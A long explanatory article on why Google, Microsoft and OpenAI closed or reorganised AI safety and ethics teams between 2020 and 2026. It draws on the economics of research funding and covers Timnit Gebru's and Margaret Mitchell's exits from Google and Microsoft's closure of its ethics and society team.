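# Disbanded AI safety and ethics teams: what they show about why companies fund safety research

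## What were these teams, and why would a company pay for them?

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) often employ staff to study the harm their systems could do. Responsible AI, also called AI ethics, deals with harms such as bias, loss of privacy and misuse in AI products. AI safety research aims to prevent serious harm from AI systems. It includes testing for dangerous abilities and work on alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers or users intend. Some of this research concerns possible future artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI about as capable as people across most intellectual tasks.

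Between 2020 and 2026, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI closed or reorganised six teams that worked on AI safety or ethics, though OpenAI disputes the latest case.

| Date | Team | What it did | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2020 to February 2021 | Google, Ethical AI | Studied bias and other harms of AI systems | One co-leader left in a disputed exit, Google locked the other out of its network, and the team got new management |
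| October 2022 to March 2023 | Microsoft, ethics and society | Helped product designers apply the company's AI principles | Microsoft cut the team to about seven people, then closed it |
| May 2024 | OpenAI, Superalignment | Researched how to keep AI systems smarter than humans under control | OpenAI closed the team |
| October 2024 | OpenAI, AGI Readiness | Advised on how prepared the company and the world were for AGI | OpenAI closed the team |
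| Reported February 2026 | OpenAI, Mission Alignment | Promoted the company's stated mission that AGI should benefit all of humanity | OpenAI moved its seven staff to other teams |
| Reported August 2026 | OpenAI, Preparedness | Assessed catastrophic risks from OpenAI's models and designed ways to contain them | Reportedly closed at the end of July; OpenAI denies it |

These teams were quite different. Microsoft's had about 30 engineers, designers and philosophers at its largest, according to Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*. Its products included a role-playing game that helped designers imagine how a feature might hurt someone. Superalignment researched AI systems that did not yet exist. Mission Alignment, whose end was first reported in Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, is a borderline case. The news site CTech lists it among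 the forerunners of Preparedness, while TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) omits it from a count of the safety structures OpenAI has dismantled.

A closure is the end of a named team, whether or not its staff or its work stay in the company. By that definition, Google's case was a reorganisation. Grant and Bass (2021), in *Google's A.I. ethics team saga takes another turn*, reported that Google placed Ethical AI and several other groups working on fairness under one executive, Marian Croak, and that the team kept its name. Preparedness is harder to classify. TNW relayed a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had shut the team and handed biological and cyber risks to senior staff in existing teams. A spokesperson replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and said that the research leaders for each subject all report to the head of safety.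 In both accounts, different people are responsible for different risks, and the dispute is over whether they still form a team. The work did continue in some form. On the day of the denial, OpenAI published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), in which it was still judging a forthcoming model against its Preparedness Framework, the written rules it uses to decide when a model's abilities have become dangerous.

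Microsoft's ethics and society group was a central team, meaning a group outside the product teams that studies or reviews their work. The usual alternative is embedding, which means moving safety staff or duties from a central team into the teams that build products or models. Companies often describe a cut to a central team as embedding. Embedding can be reasonable, because a central team's warnings can end up filed and ignored, as TNW points out, and its staff work at a distance from the engineers who know the models best. But a named team gives regulators, reporters and employees somebody to hold responsible for a decision.

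### Why companies underfund knowledge that others can use

A company with a safety team has to pay salaries, and much alignment research also needs compute, the computing capacity (mostly specialised chips) used to train and run AI models. Product teams want the same chips. In return, the company receives mainly knowledge, and economists have argued since the 1950s that private firms spend too little on producing knowledge.

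Richard Nelson concluded in a 1959 article, *The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research*, that a society relying on private firms alone would do too little basic research. Basic research seeks understanding, usually without a particular product in view. Its results are hard to predict, and many of the benefits go to people who did not pay for it. Albuquerque (2008) explains Nelson's reasoning about a single firm in *Apresentação*, an introduction to a reprint of the article. Even a firm that sees strong demand for an invention may rationally decide not to pursue it, because with current scientific knowledge the expected cost exceeds the expected revenue. The firm will seek the missing knowledge only if it expects to get it cheaply.

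In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, Kenneth Arrow (1962) reached the same conclusion with a more general argument. He treated research as the production of information and gave three reasons why a market economy underspends on it. Research is risky because nobody can predict what the money spent on it will yield. The firm that pays can capture only part of the value, because using a discovery tends to reveal it and employees who change jobs take what they know with them. And information costs the same to produce however many firms use it, so any price above the cost of passing it on shuts out some users who would have benefited.

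Arrow gives the example of a metal that is found, after long testing, to resist high heat. In principle, everyone who uses the metal for that property should pay the discoverer, and so should the next inventor who is prompted to test related metals. No patent law could collect all those payments. Selling the finding privately is also difficult, because the buyer can't tell what the information is worth until he has it, and by then he has it for free. Arrow expected underinvestment to be worst in basic research, because its output is used only in further research.

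Safety work fits this description fairly well. Suppose a test for hidden flaws in AI models costs $10 million to develop and would save each of five AI companies $4 million. Together they would save $20 million, twice the cost, but none of them would pay for the test alone. The test would also spare people outside the industry from harm, but no company would earn revenue from that benefit. A company could keep the test secret to get an edge over its rivals, but then the rivals' customers would go unprotected. Microsoft's ethics and society team instead posted its toolkit publicly, which is good for the world but also lets competitors use it for free.

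Size helps with the risk. A large corporation that runs many small projects acts, in Arrow's phrase, as "its own insurance company", because the successes cover the failures. One might therefore expect a monopolist to be the best patron of all, with ample profits and nobody to copy its work. Arrow's model points the other way. Suppose that at a price of *p* dollars buyers take 100 − *p* units of a product, and that a new process cuts the cost of a unit from $60 to $40:

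- A monopolist facing these buyers does best to charge $80 before the invention and $70 after it. Its profit goes from $400 to $900, so the invention is worth $500 to it.
- In a competitive industry the price starts at $60 and sales at 40 units. An outside inventor can charge producers a royalty of $20 on every unit and collect $800.

The monopolist gains less because part of its new profit replaces profit it already had. Arrow acknowledged that a monopolist may find it easier to keep the value of its discoveries, which would partly offset this. Still, high profits let a company pay for research without giving it much more reason to do so.

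### Why some companies pay anyway

Firms still spend their own money on research that partly benefits others. In *Why do firms do basic research (with their own money)?*, first published in 1990, Rosenberg (2009) starts from the common view that basic research returns more to society than to the firm, and asks why any firm does it. AcaWiki's summary of the paper gives several answers. Basic research is a very long-term investment, so established firms that can plan far ahead may find it worthwhile, and investors in young firms sometimes back it as a gamble on a large payoff. Some of it happens by accident, when engineers working on a practical problem discover a fundamental result. Scientists also have aims that differ from their employer's. A firm may need to take part in a research community to keep up with it. When the buyer is a government, research can also serve as evidence of competence.

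In *Absorptive Capacity* (1990), Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal gave that name to a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside knowledge, take it in and apply it commercially. This ability depends mostly on what the firm's staff already know. They cite a study in which students who had learned the programming language Pascal picked up a second language, LISP, much more effectively than beginners did. Similarly, they argue, a company that does its own research can make better use of everybody else's. The findings that Arrow saw leaking from other laboratories are therefore worth something only to firms with staff who can understand them, which gives firms a reason to employ such staff.

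The theory holds that knowledge builds on earlier knowledge, so a firm that fails to invest in a field early may be unable to develop the skill later, and a company that disperses its experts may not be able to reassemble them when it needs them. The theory also favours embedding safety experts in product teams, provided the teams receive people with real expertise and don't just add safety to existing job descriptions. Cohen and Levinthal warn against relying on a central "gatekeeper" to bring in outside knowledge when technology is changing fast and nobody knows which part of the firm will need it. They would rather expose many people to outside knowledge, and even with a gatekeeper, colleagues need enough background to understand what he passes on.

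Nelson later thought his early argument had left something out. In *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"* (2006), he observed that he and Arrow had treated research as a problem of "market failure", which explains universities and public laboratories only by what markets do badly. He had also come to reject the idea that basic research is done without thought of practical use. At Bell Laboratories, William Shockley's team built an amplifier that worked, but not in the way they had predicted, and the puzzle led Shockley to a new theory and a Nobel Prize. Nelson counted computer science among the fields where deep understanding and practical problems go together. If alignment research is like this, some of it may pay for itself, and Nelson's 1959 argument applies fully only to the rest.

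### Six motives and what each predicts

A motive is the benefit a company expects from research. The economics suggests several, and the position of AI companies adds others.

Spare profits are money beyond what competition forces a company to spend, which its leaders can use at their discretion. Bell Laboratories is the classic example of research funded this way. It belonged to AT&T, which held a near-monopoly on American telephone service. Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi (2018), in *A theory of the US innovation ecosystem*, put its staff at 15,000 in the late 1960s, about 1,200 of them with doctorates. Such laboratories have since declined, and research, as opposed to development, fell from 28% of American corporate R&D in 1985 to less than 20% in 2015. Arora and colleagues explain the fall largely by the growth of universities and start-ups, from which large firms could get inventions without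 running a laboratory. So a company that closes a research team may be short of money, or it may have found another source of research.

A company may also expect safety work to improve its product. A model that follows instructions reliably is easier to sell, and if the same research makes a model both safer and more useful, the company recovers part of the cost from its customers. This is the simplest reply to Arrow, because the research can be profitable without staying secret, as long as it improves the company's own product soon enough.

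The law can give a company a reason to fund safety work when the market does not. A statute may require it to test its models or report accidents, and the prospect of a lawsuit gives it a financial reason to prevent harm to people outside the company. But liability can also make a safety team unwelcome, because such teams sometimes describe risks in writing. Platformer noted that their warnings can cause legal trouble if they come out in discovery, the stage of an American lawsuit when each side must hand over relevant documents.

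Customers, investors and officials cannot inspect a company's models for themselves, so they may judge it by the research it publishes and the experts it employs, much as Rosenberg's government buyers did. A team's value to the company's reputation depends on what these outsiders can see, and the team can quickly destroy that value by criticising its employer in public.

A separate reason to fund a safety team is to hire and keep researchers, who are few and whom rival companies also want. Arrow noted that rewards other than money are important to people who do research. If scarce engineers want to work on safety, or want colleagues who do, a safety team is in effect a job benefit, and it may be worth funding even if the company never uses its findings.

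Leaders' conviction is a "benefit" only in a loose sense, since a founder or chief executive who believes that AI could do great harm may pay for research that never earns anything. A team funded for this reason needs a sponsor, a senior person with the power to win it budget and protection. Conviction can coexist with any of the other motives, and it is the hardest to observe because leaders have good reason to claim it whether or not they hold it.

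When a rival gains ground or investors want more revenue, a company has to choose which work to give up. Companies with different motives for funding safety research make different choices.

| Motive | Cut first when competition sharpens | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| Spare profits | Work with the most distant payoff, whatever its subject | Only what competition itself makes necessary |
| Product improvement | Work whose results users of current products would not notice | Work that makes current models more useful or reliable |
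| Legal duty and liability | Studies and advice that no law or likely lawsuit calls for | Required tests, records and reports, with the staff who produce them |
| Reputation | Internal work that outsiders cannot see | Published policies, named teams and well-known experts |
| Hiring and retention | Teams whose specialists rivals are not trying to recruit | The projects and freedoms that scarce researchers ask for |
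| Leaders' conviction | Teams whose sponsor leaves or loses influence | Teams whose sponsor stays in power, even if their work has no commercial use |

Some of these predictions coincide, which limits what any one closure can show about a company's motives. Research on AI systems far beyond today's has a distant payoff, does little for current products and may answer no present legal duty, so dropping it fits three motives equally well. Keeping it through intense commercial competition would be more informative, because the likelier explanation would then be a committed leader or the need to attract researchers. Tests for dangerous abilities are hard to interpret when they survive, since legal duty and reputation are both reasons to keep them. An observer could separate these two motives by checking whether the company maintains tests that the law requires but no outsider sees, and whether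 it keeps public promises that no law enforces. It also matters whether the team or the work disappears. A company that cares mainly about reputation has reason to keep the team's name after the work has dwindled, whereas one that wants better products can drop the name and move the useful researchers into its product teams.

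## What happened to Google's Ethical AI team?

Google's Ethical AI team began in 2017, mainly because Margaret Mitchell pushed for it. She had come from Microsoft the year before to work on fairness, meaning whether an AI system treats different groups of people equally well. According to Bloomberg's *Google Turmoil Exposes Cracks Long in Making for Top AI Watchdog*, two colleagues who shared her interest asked her to manage them, and the three became the team. Alex Hanna, who joined later, said Google had not started the team out of generosity.

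Google's managers were nervous about fairness research from the beginning. Simonite (2021) reported in *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* that the company's first paper on fairness in machine learning waited for months while managers debated whether to publish on discrimination at all. Mitchell chose smile-detection software for her first paper at Google, partly because smiles seemed a harmless topic, but she still had to sit through rounds of meetings with lawyers about race and gender.

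Timnit Gebru joined as co-leader in September 2018. While working at Microsoft, she had co-written a study of software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. The software was nearly perfect on white men and highly inaccurate on Black women. Microsoft's own product was among those she tested, and the company's research lab put the press coverage on its homepage.

The team grew to about a dozen people, who published research and advised product teams. They got Gmail to stop suggesting "he" in replies to messages about an engineer. They also invented model cards, short documents stating where an AI model works well and where it fails, which Google's cloud division adopted. They helped persuade Google to sell face recognition only to vetted media companies, and only for recognising public figures, while Microsoft and Amazon sold it for almost any use. So at least once, Google took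 the team's advice even though it lost revenue by doing so. Google had other groups working on AI harms, but Simonite describes them as more closely tied to business priorities.

### The "Stochastic Parrots" paper

Large language models are AI systems that learn statistical patterns from huge amounts of text and use them to interpret or produce language. By 2020 Google was using one of them, its own BERT, in its search engine. That September Gebru asked Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, to write a paper with her about the models' risks. Seven people worked on it, five of them at Google.

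In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) drew on earlier studies, rather than new experiments, to argue that researchers should stop treating ever larger models as the obvious way forward. Their first concern was energy use, and they cited an estimate that one training procedure had emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about 5 tonnes a year for an average person. They added that the people most exposed to climate change were often those least served by English-language models.

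Their second concern was that training data from the internet can be vast without being diverse. OpenAI had gathered the text for its model GPT-2 by following links posted on Reddit, where 67% of American users were men and 64% were aged 18 to 29. Filtering can make the imbalance worse, since a list of banned sexual words also removes pages written by gay and transgender people. Nobody can check a dataset of that size after collecting it, so Bender and colleagues recommended collecting only as much text as a project can afford to document.

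"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" also argued that language models were diverting research. It said a model could pass tests of understanding by exploiting patterns in the wording, so beating the tests taught researchers little about how to build a machine that understands. Its last argument, which gave the paper its title, was that readers take fluent text to be meaningful, even though a model stitches words together by probability, like a parrot with no idea of what it is repeating. The paper gave the example of a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested after Facebook's software translated his "good morning" as "attack them".

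### Gebru's exit

Jeff Dean, Google's head of AI, knew about the paper in October and told Gebru he would learn from reading it. In late November, one of his vice presidents, Megan Kacholia, ordered her to retract it or remove the Google authors' names, and gave her about a week. Gebru's manager, Samy Bengio, was told to read her a document listing the paper's faults but not to send it to her. Gebru said the document called the paper too bleak and claimed that Google had engineered its own language models to avoid the problems the paper described.

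On 1 December Gebru told Kacholia that she would remove her name from the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and set up a more open process for the future. Otherwise she would leave, once she had time to prepare her team. The same day she wrote to an internal mailing list for women. She told colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity, because nobody was accountable for the results, and to consider pressure from outside the company. Platformer published the message in *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*. The next day Kacholia rejected the conditions and ended Gebru's employment immediately, saying that parts of the message were inconsistent with what Google expected of a manager.

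Google says Gebru resigned, and she says she was fired. She had said she would leave if Google refused her terms, which supports the company's version. But she had proposed a later departure date, and Google moved it forward partly because of what she had written to colleagues, which looks more like a dismissal.

Dean defended the decision in an email to staff, which Platformer also printed. He wrote that the authors had shared the paper a day before the deadline, though Google required two weeks' notice, and that it ignored research on making models more efficient and less biased. Several researchers told Bloomberg that Google did not enforce the two-week rule evenly. Nicolas Le Roux, a Google researcher quoted in MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020), said reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive material and never for the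 quality of the literature review.

Dean also later told staff that the paper's environmental data were "off by close to a factor of a hundred", according to *Google to alter how it reviews research, recording reveals* (2021), a Reuters report in BusinessLIVE. Gebru replied that many of Google's peers had cited the same source. Even if Dean was right, authors can correct a figure and add references. The conference's reviewers accepted the paper, and it appeared in March 2021 without the names of three of its Google authors. Mitchell, who said the company had ordered her name removed too, was listed as "Shmargaret Shmitchell".

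### New management and a second firing

Kahn (2020) reported in *Backlash against Google grows over firing of prominent Black A.I. researcher* that by 4 December more than 1,400 people, nearly 600 of them Google employees, had signed a protest letter. Almost 2,700 employees eventually signed. The team asked Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, for an apology and for Gebru's return. Nine Democrats in Congress wrote to question Pichai's commitment to preventing harm from AI.

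On 18 February 2021, Google put Marian Croak, a vice president of engineering, in charge of a new Responsible AI centre that combined ten teams. She reported to Dean. Grant and Bass reported that Kacholia would no longer oversee the researchers, which met part of the team's demands. But several members told VentureBeat that they had learned of the reorganisation from the press. Mitchell, whom Google had locked out of its systems in January, also learned of it that way. She wrote on Twitter that she seemed to have been "completely erased" and her team "taken", according to Android Central's *Google hopes appointing a Black woman to lead its AI teams*.

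Google fired Mitchell the next day. The company said she had violated its code of conduct and security policies, including by removing confidential business documents and other employees' private data. Mitchell had used an automated script to search her email for evidence of discrimination, and a person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that she had sent correspondence with Gebru to a personal account. She said she had acted to raise concerns about race and gender inequity and about Gebru's firing. Kahn (2021) reported in *Google fires another co-lead of its A.I. ethics research group* that when Google first suspended Mitchell's access, the Alphabet Workers Union, to which she belonged, said it was worried about retaliation. Google's and Mitchell's accounts could both be true, since an employee can break a security rule while collecting evidence against her employer.

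Google kept the team after it lost both leaders. Its members continued existing projects, including a study of whether self-driving cars from Waymo, Google's sister company, detect pedestrians equally well regardless of skin colour. Waymo kept the right to decide whether they could publish the results. Bengio, who had lost responsibility for the team in the reorganisation, resigned in April 2021 and went to Apple. Hanna and software engineer Dylan Baker left in February 2022 for a research institute that Gebru had founded.

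### Control over publication

Google began tightening its review of research before Gebru's paper existed. *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020), a Reuters investigation published in Insurance Journal, reports that in June 2020 Google started asking researchers to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before working on any of dozens of subjects, including China, the oil industry and bias in Google's own services. Reuters could not establish whether Gebru's paper went through this process.

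Researchers on at least three other papers were asked not to show Google's technology in a negative light. One paper was about recommendation systems such as YouTube's. A senior manager told its authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but not to hide real challenges, and they removed every reference to Google products. The draft had warned that such systems can spread disinformation and polarise voters, but the published version instead described how they can promote accurate information and fairness.

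Another paper showed that language models can reproduce personal data and copyrighted text from their training material. One of its authors, Nicholas Carlini, wrote to hundreds of colleagues in February 2021 that company lawyers had made "deeply insidious" edits, such as changing "dangers" to "risks", and had cut the finding about copyrighted content. Google replied that it did not object to the topic and had corrected legal terms that the authors used inaccurately. Correcting legal terms might explain why "breach" was removed, but it hardly explains why "concerns" was changed to "considerations".

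At a staff meeting on the day of Mitchell's firing, Dean admitted that the rules were confusing. Managers promised a questionnaire by the end of June that would spare most papers extra vetting. But one of Dean's memos from the month of the meeting also gave lawyers a permanent role in reviewing sensitive research. Hanna still found the process arbitrary when she left, because a paper's fate depended on which reviewer it got, according to Tech Brew's *One year after promising to double AI ethics team* (2022). Google declined to tell Tech Brew whether it had changed the process.

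### The promise to expand, and later reorganisations

In May 2021 Croak announced that her group would double to 200 researchers and that Pichai would raise the budget for evaluating products. *Google Plans To Double AI Ethics Research Staff* (Mickle, 2021) gave no firm deadline, only "the coming years". A year later Google gave Tech Brew no figures on staff or funding. Croak said her teams were still growing, while Hanna said the doubling "definitely hasn't happened". Hanna had left nine months after the announcement, so her statement isn't conclusive. Still, Google was under criticism for its treatment of ethics researchers, so it would have had good reason to publicise hiring a hundred more.

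More staff would not necessarily have meant more influence. Blake Lemoine, an engineer in the division, told Tech Brew that product teams elsewhere in Google did not have to get an ethics review from his group. He said its researchers had to persuade those teams that ethics would improve the product, and if they failed, the product went ahead without them. He said YouTube was an exception because its staff hear from customers when something goes wrong.

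Competition intensified after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022. In April 2023 Google announced that it was merging its main AI lab, Google Brain, with DeepMind, a London laboratory it owned, to form Google DeepMind. Responsible AI would stay in Google Research under a different executive, James Manyika. This put the group in a different organisation from the one building Google's leading models, though Google DeepMind had its own safety researchers. The same week, Fortune (2023) relayed complaints from Google workers that the company was compromising on misinformation and other harms to catch up with ChatGPT.

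Google also reorganised a separate group called Responsible Innovation, which checked projects against the company's published AI principles. It had about 30 people and carried out more than 500 reviews in 2023, according to BTW Media. In January 2024 its founder, Jen Gennai, left, and Google moved 90% of the staff to its trust and safety department, which fights abuse of Google's services. Nobody reported layoffs. A spokesman said the move would strengthen the work and extend it across the company, but would not say who would handle the reviews.

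Three months later Google moved Responsible AI into Google DeepMind. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google announces huge company shakeup to ensure it remains at forefront* (2024), Google said it wanted the team's experts closer to the people who design and build the models. The move reversed the 2023 separation and is a form of embedding, but moving a team into a division does not by itself give it a say over what the division releases.

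### Did Google punish criticism or conduct?

The order of events suggests that criticism of a core product started the dispute. Kacholia demanded the retraction before Gebru had set any conditions or written to the mailing list, and she told Gebru that product leaders were among those who objected. Earlier that year, Google had asked other researchers to tone down their papers. An employee who knew the review process told Simonite that research met more resistance the closer it came to search and advertising, the company's oldest and most powerful businesses.

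Intolerance of criticism does not explain why the dispute ended so harshly. The paper surveyed known problems, and an academic who read it called it "middle of the road". Google was willing to let it appear without the company's name. Google also published Carlini's paper, which contained new evidence of a flaw in language models, and reports of his angry email mention no penalty.

Gebru's relations with management explain more about her departure. In 2018 she and a colleague had reported that a Google researcher faced accusations of sexual harassment at another institution. After Google dismissed him, he threatened legal action, and the company advised the two women to find their own lawyers. Those lawyers then threatened to sue Google. In 2020 she clashed with colleagues on a mailing list about racism and sexism. A Google source told Simonite that managers had withheld details of their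 objections to the paper because they feared she would spread them around the company. Her ultimatum and her email urging outside pressure gave those managers a reason to let her go. Mitchell's transfer of files gave them a more ordinary reason to dismiss her.

But a dispute over conduct cannot explain the original order to withdraw the paper, the reviewers' anonymity, or the edits to papers by people whom nobody accused of misconduct. The conduct was also connected to the research, because both women were protesting against how Google had treated them and their work. Gebru blames her exit on racism and sexism as well as censorship.

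Some insiders suspected a turf war between Ethical AI and responsible AI groups that worked more closely with product teams. When 40 Google employees met in September 2020 to discuss the future of language models, two of those groups attended, but nobody invited Ethical AI. Such a rivalry could help explain who objected to the paper, but the evidence for it is thin.

Most likely, Google wanted to control criticism of a valuable technology, and Gebru's open defiance turned an argument over a paper into a dismissal. Saving money does not appear to have been a motive. The team had about a dozen people, under an executive who oversaw more than 3,000, and three months after firing Mitchell, Google was promising to spend more on AI ethics. It kept funding responsible AI research but gave lawyers and product teams more say over what the researchers could publish. If Google was trying to protect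 its reputation, it failed. Dean conceded in May 2021 that the company had taken a "reputational hit". Mitchell had told executives beforehand that publishing the paper would help them argue that Google could police itself.

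## Why did Microsoft close one responsible AI team and keep others?

In March 2023, Microsoft closed its ethics and society team, one of several groups at the company working on responsible AI. The groups all had the same chief executive and drew on the same finances, so a shortage of money cannot by itself explain why only one closed. The groups Microsoft kept had different tasks, served different people and had the support of different executives.

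### Helping designers imagine harm

The leader of the ethics and society team described its methods in Microsoft's *Responsible innovation*. In the team's role-playing game, Judgment Call, the people building a product write reviews of it from the point of view of someone it affects, describing how it might harm them. The game was meant to let colleagues who dislike conflict raise objections safely.

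The team published two other exercises with it. In Harms Modeling, a product team lists ways its technology could hurt people, from psychological distress to the erosion of democracy, and rates each for severity and likelihood, much as security engineers rate possible attacks. A Community Jury brings a product's makers together with people the product will affect. A neutral moderator helps those people question the makers and suggest changes.

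Much of the team's work was consulting. Sharon Lo, a product manager on the team, said in Brown Alumni Magazine's *The Ethics Team* (2020) that she would join people who had spent months on a product and ask them to brainstorm all the bad things it could do. A former employee told Platformer that colleagues did not know how to apply the company's AI principles, so the team showed them how and wrote rules where none existed.

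In 2022 the team examined Bing Image Creator, which uses OpenAI's DALL-E model to make pictures from written descriptions. The team's researchers wrote in a memo that a prompt containing only an artist's name and a medium, such as painting, could produce images almost indistinguishable from the artist's own work. They expected complaints from artists and damage to Microsoft's brand. They also doubted that many artists had agreed to let their work be used as training data, and objected to OpenAI's terms, which gave users full ownership of the images.

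The researchers proposed blocking prompts that named living artists and creating a marketplace that would offer an artist's real work to anyone who searched for the artist's name. Employees told Platformer that Microsoft did neither before releasing the tool in a few countries that October. Microsoft replied that it had modified the tool before launch to address the memo's concerns. Both accounts can be true, since Microsoft could have made other changes. The memo's main argument was about Microsoft's reputation, but its proposals would have protected artists, who were not the tool's customers.

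### The race to release OpenAI's models

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, decided in the summer of 2022 that OpenAI's technology was ready and pushed every product team to adopt AI, according to *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, a New York Times report reprinted by Communications Today. That October, Microsoft cut the ethics and society team to about seven people, and most of the others moved to different groups in the company.

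Platformer obtained a recording of the meeting at which John Montgomery, corporate vice president of AI, discussed the change with the team. He said Nadella and the chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, were applying "very very high" pressure to get OpenAI's newest models to customers fast, and that much of the team would move because of it. One employee asked him to reconsider, citing the harm Microsoft had already done to society. Montgomery refused because "the pressures remain the same". But he also said the team was "evolving" rather than going away, with more of the work happening inside product teams and less in the central hub.

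The recording is unusually good evidence of motive because Montgomery was talking to his own staff, not the press. It shows that the rush to release products drove the October cut, but not whether executives thought the team was slowing products down or just wanted its people elsewhere.

The staff who remained joined daily meetings with the group building a chatbot into Bing, Microsoft's search engine. In December Montgomery told them by email that their work was still vital. After the chatbot's release in February 2023, they recorded their remaining concerns that users might depend on it too much, believe its errors or mistake it for a human. On 6 March Montgomery told them in a video call that Microsoft was eliminating the team. The same month another executive, Sam Schillace, wrote in an internal email that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" to worry now about things the company could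 fix later.

Microsoft closed the team as part of a layoff of 10,000 people, about 5% of its workforce according to Popular Science's *Microsoft lays off entire AI ethics team while going all out on ChatGPT*. Mackie (2023), in *AI Ethics Team Gutted at Microsoft*, noted that Microsoft also cut other whole teams, including the one behind AltspaceVR, a virtual reality service. The layoffs may explain why the last seven people lost their jobs when most of their former colleagues had been transferred. They do not explain the October cut, which came three months before Microsoft announced the layoffs. Seven salaries were also tiny compared with the $11 billion Microsoft had invested in OpenAI, according to Platformer.

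Microsoft gave a fuller explanation in May. Natasha Crampton, its chief responsible AI officer, wrote in Microsoft's *Reflecting on our responsible AI program* (2023) that the company had moved former members into user research and design teams, where their expertise would be useful. She said it had also invested in the team responsible for the Azure OpenAI Service, which gives business customers access to OpenAI's models. It then "wound down" what was left, she wrote, because it had learned from experience which structures got responsible AI practices adopted. Crampton did not mention the pressure that Montgomery had described or say how much of the Azure investment paid for safety work.

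### The groups Microsoft kept

The oldest surviving group is Aether, a committee of experts from across the company. Eric Horvitz and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, started it in 2016, according to *Aether Committee*, a history on Horvitz's website. In 2019 Aether helped create the Office of Responsible AI, which took over its more formal duties. Microsoft had also set up an AI red team in 2018, which attacks the company's own AI systems to find their weaknesses, according to its *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2024). Later figures are in the next two annual reports, *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) and *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026).

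| Group | Task | Whom it serves | Published size or output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics and society (closed) | Helped designers foresee harm and apply the AI principles | Product teams | About 30 people in 2020, seven at closure |
| Office of Responsible AI | Writes AI rules, reviews high-risk uses, works on public policy | Product teams, staff building systems for customers, senior leaders | Over 450 high-risk reviews from July 2025 to June 2026 |
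| Aether and research groups | Study new risks and ways to measure them | Senior leaders, the Office, engineers | A new lab and 24 one-year fellowships in 2024 |
| AI red team | Attacks models and products to find failures | Product teams | 67 operations in 2024, over 100 in 2025 |

A project must go through the Office's Sensitive Uses review if the system could seriously injure someone, affect a person's legal status or life opportunities, or restrict human rights. The ethics and society team's Harms Modeling exercise covered much the same harms, so a loss of interest in the subject does not explain why Microsoft closed that team. Unlike the exercise, the Office's review is compulsory. According to *Aether Committee*, these reviews have led Microsoft to decline or limit some customers' projects, so a group could cost the company sales and still survive.

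But the Office's authority had limits. Five current and former employees told the New York Times that Microsoft did not consistently enforce its guidelines. Three people who worked on the Bing chatbot said ethics experts could not find out what data OpenAI had used to train its systems. Crampton replied that key people had access to the data.

The research groups' work ranges from advice to engineering. Aether organised studies of GPT-4 and the programming assistant GitHub Copilot months before their general release, and gave its findings to senior leaders and the product teams. The Sociotechnical Alignment Center, part of Microsoft Research, studies whether a test measures the harm it is meant to. In 2026 Microsoft released software, based partly on that work, that generates tests from a written description of how an AI system should behave. AI Frontiers, the lab founded in 2024, tries to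 make AI systems more capable and efficient as well as safer, so only part of its budget would count as safety spending.

The red team is a central team, and in 2024 it tested every flagship model that Microsoft added to the Azure OpenAI Service. That team survived and grew, and the Office survived too, which is evidence against the claim that Microsoft simply preferred embedded staff to central teams. Microsoft did embed some responsible AI work, through staff it calls Responsible AI Champions, but it kept a central group to direct them.

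The ethics and society team seems never to have belonged to that centre. In *4 Lessons on Designing Responsible, Ethical Tech*, Green and Lim (2020) summarised a case study of Microsoft written well before the closure. They described a hub of three groups, made up of Aether, the Office and an engineering group that helped colleagues use responsible AI tools. They did not list the ethics and society team, though they praised two games it had made, Judgment Call and Community Jury, which Microsoft could keep using after the team had gone.

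### Did total investment rise?

When the closure became public, a spokesperson said that Microsoft's investment in responsible AI had grown along with the technology. Meyer (2023) reported in *Microsoft’s A.I. ethics layoffs send a worrying signal* that the company's evidence was that over six years it had expanded the Office and added people to product teams to make sure those teams followed its AI principles. Microsoft dates the start of its responsible AI efforts to 2017, so almost any staff in 2023 would have counted as growth. The comparison doesn't show whether the total fell between 2020, when the ethics and society team was largest, and the team's closure.

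Crampton wrote in a May 2023 article that nearly 350 people at Microsoft worked on responsible AI, 129 of them full time and the rest as a core part of their jobs. A year later Microsoft reported over 400 people, more than half of them full time. The total had risen by 16.6% in the second half of 2023, or about 58 people. The number working on responsible AI full time had risen by more than 70, so Microsoft must have either moved some of the others to full-time work on it or changed how it counted them. Crampton had promised in the May article to move people to full-time work.

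These figures support the claim for the period after the closure, when Microsoft was also responding to criticism of it. They are weaker evidence for the months of the cuts, because Microsoft gave no comparable total for autumn 2022. They also cover headcount but not spending, and are of little help in judging whether safety work kept pace with Microsoft's rapidly growing AI business.

The 2024 report listed staff growth among its key takeaways. The key takeaways for 2025 and 2026 give no staff total, and the 2026 ones count reviews instead. The Office has handled more than 1,900 Sensitive Uses cases since 2019, including about 450 in the year to June 2026, roughly twice the annual average for earlier years. In the same year, Microsoft reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features, or about ten every working day. It had simplified the process so that a few factual questions sort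 each product by risk, so the number of reviews doesn't measure how thorough they were.

Even if the total grew throughout, the mix of work changed. Microsoft said the growth in full-time staff in late 2023 was in shared responsible AI infrastructure, red teaming and checks on whether products were ready for launch, all of which help to get a product released. Judgment Call was also meant to improve products, but it had the broader aim of considering how a product would affect people who might never use it.

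### What protected the survivors?

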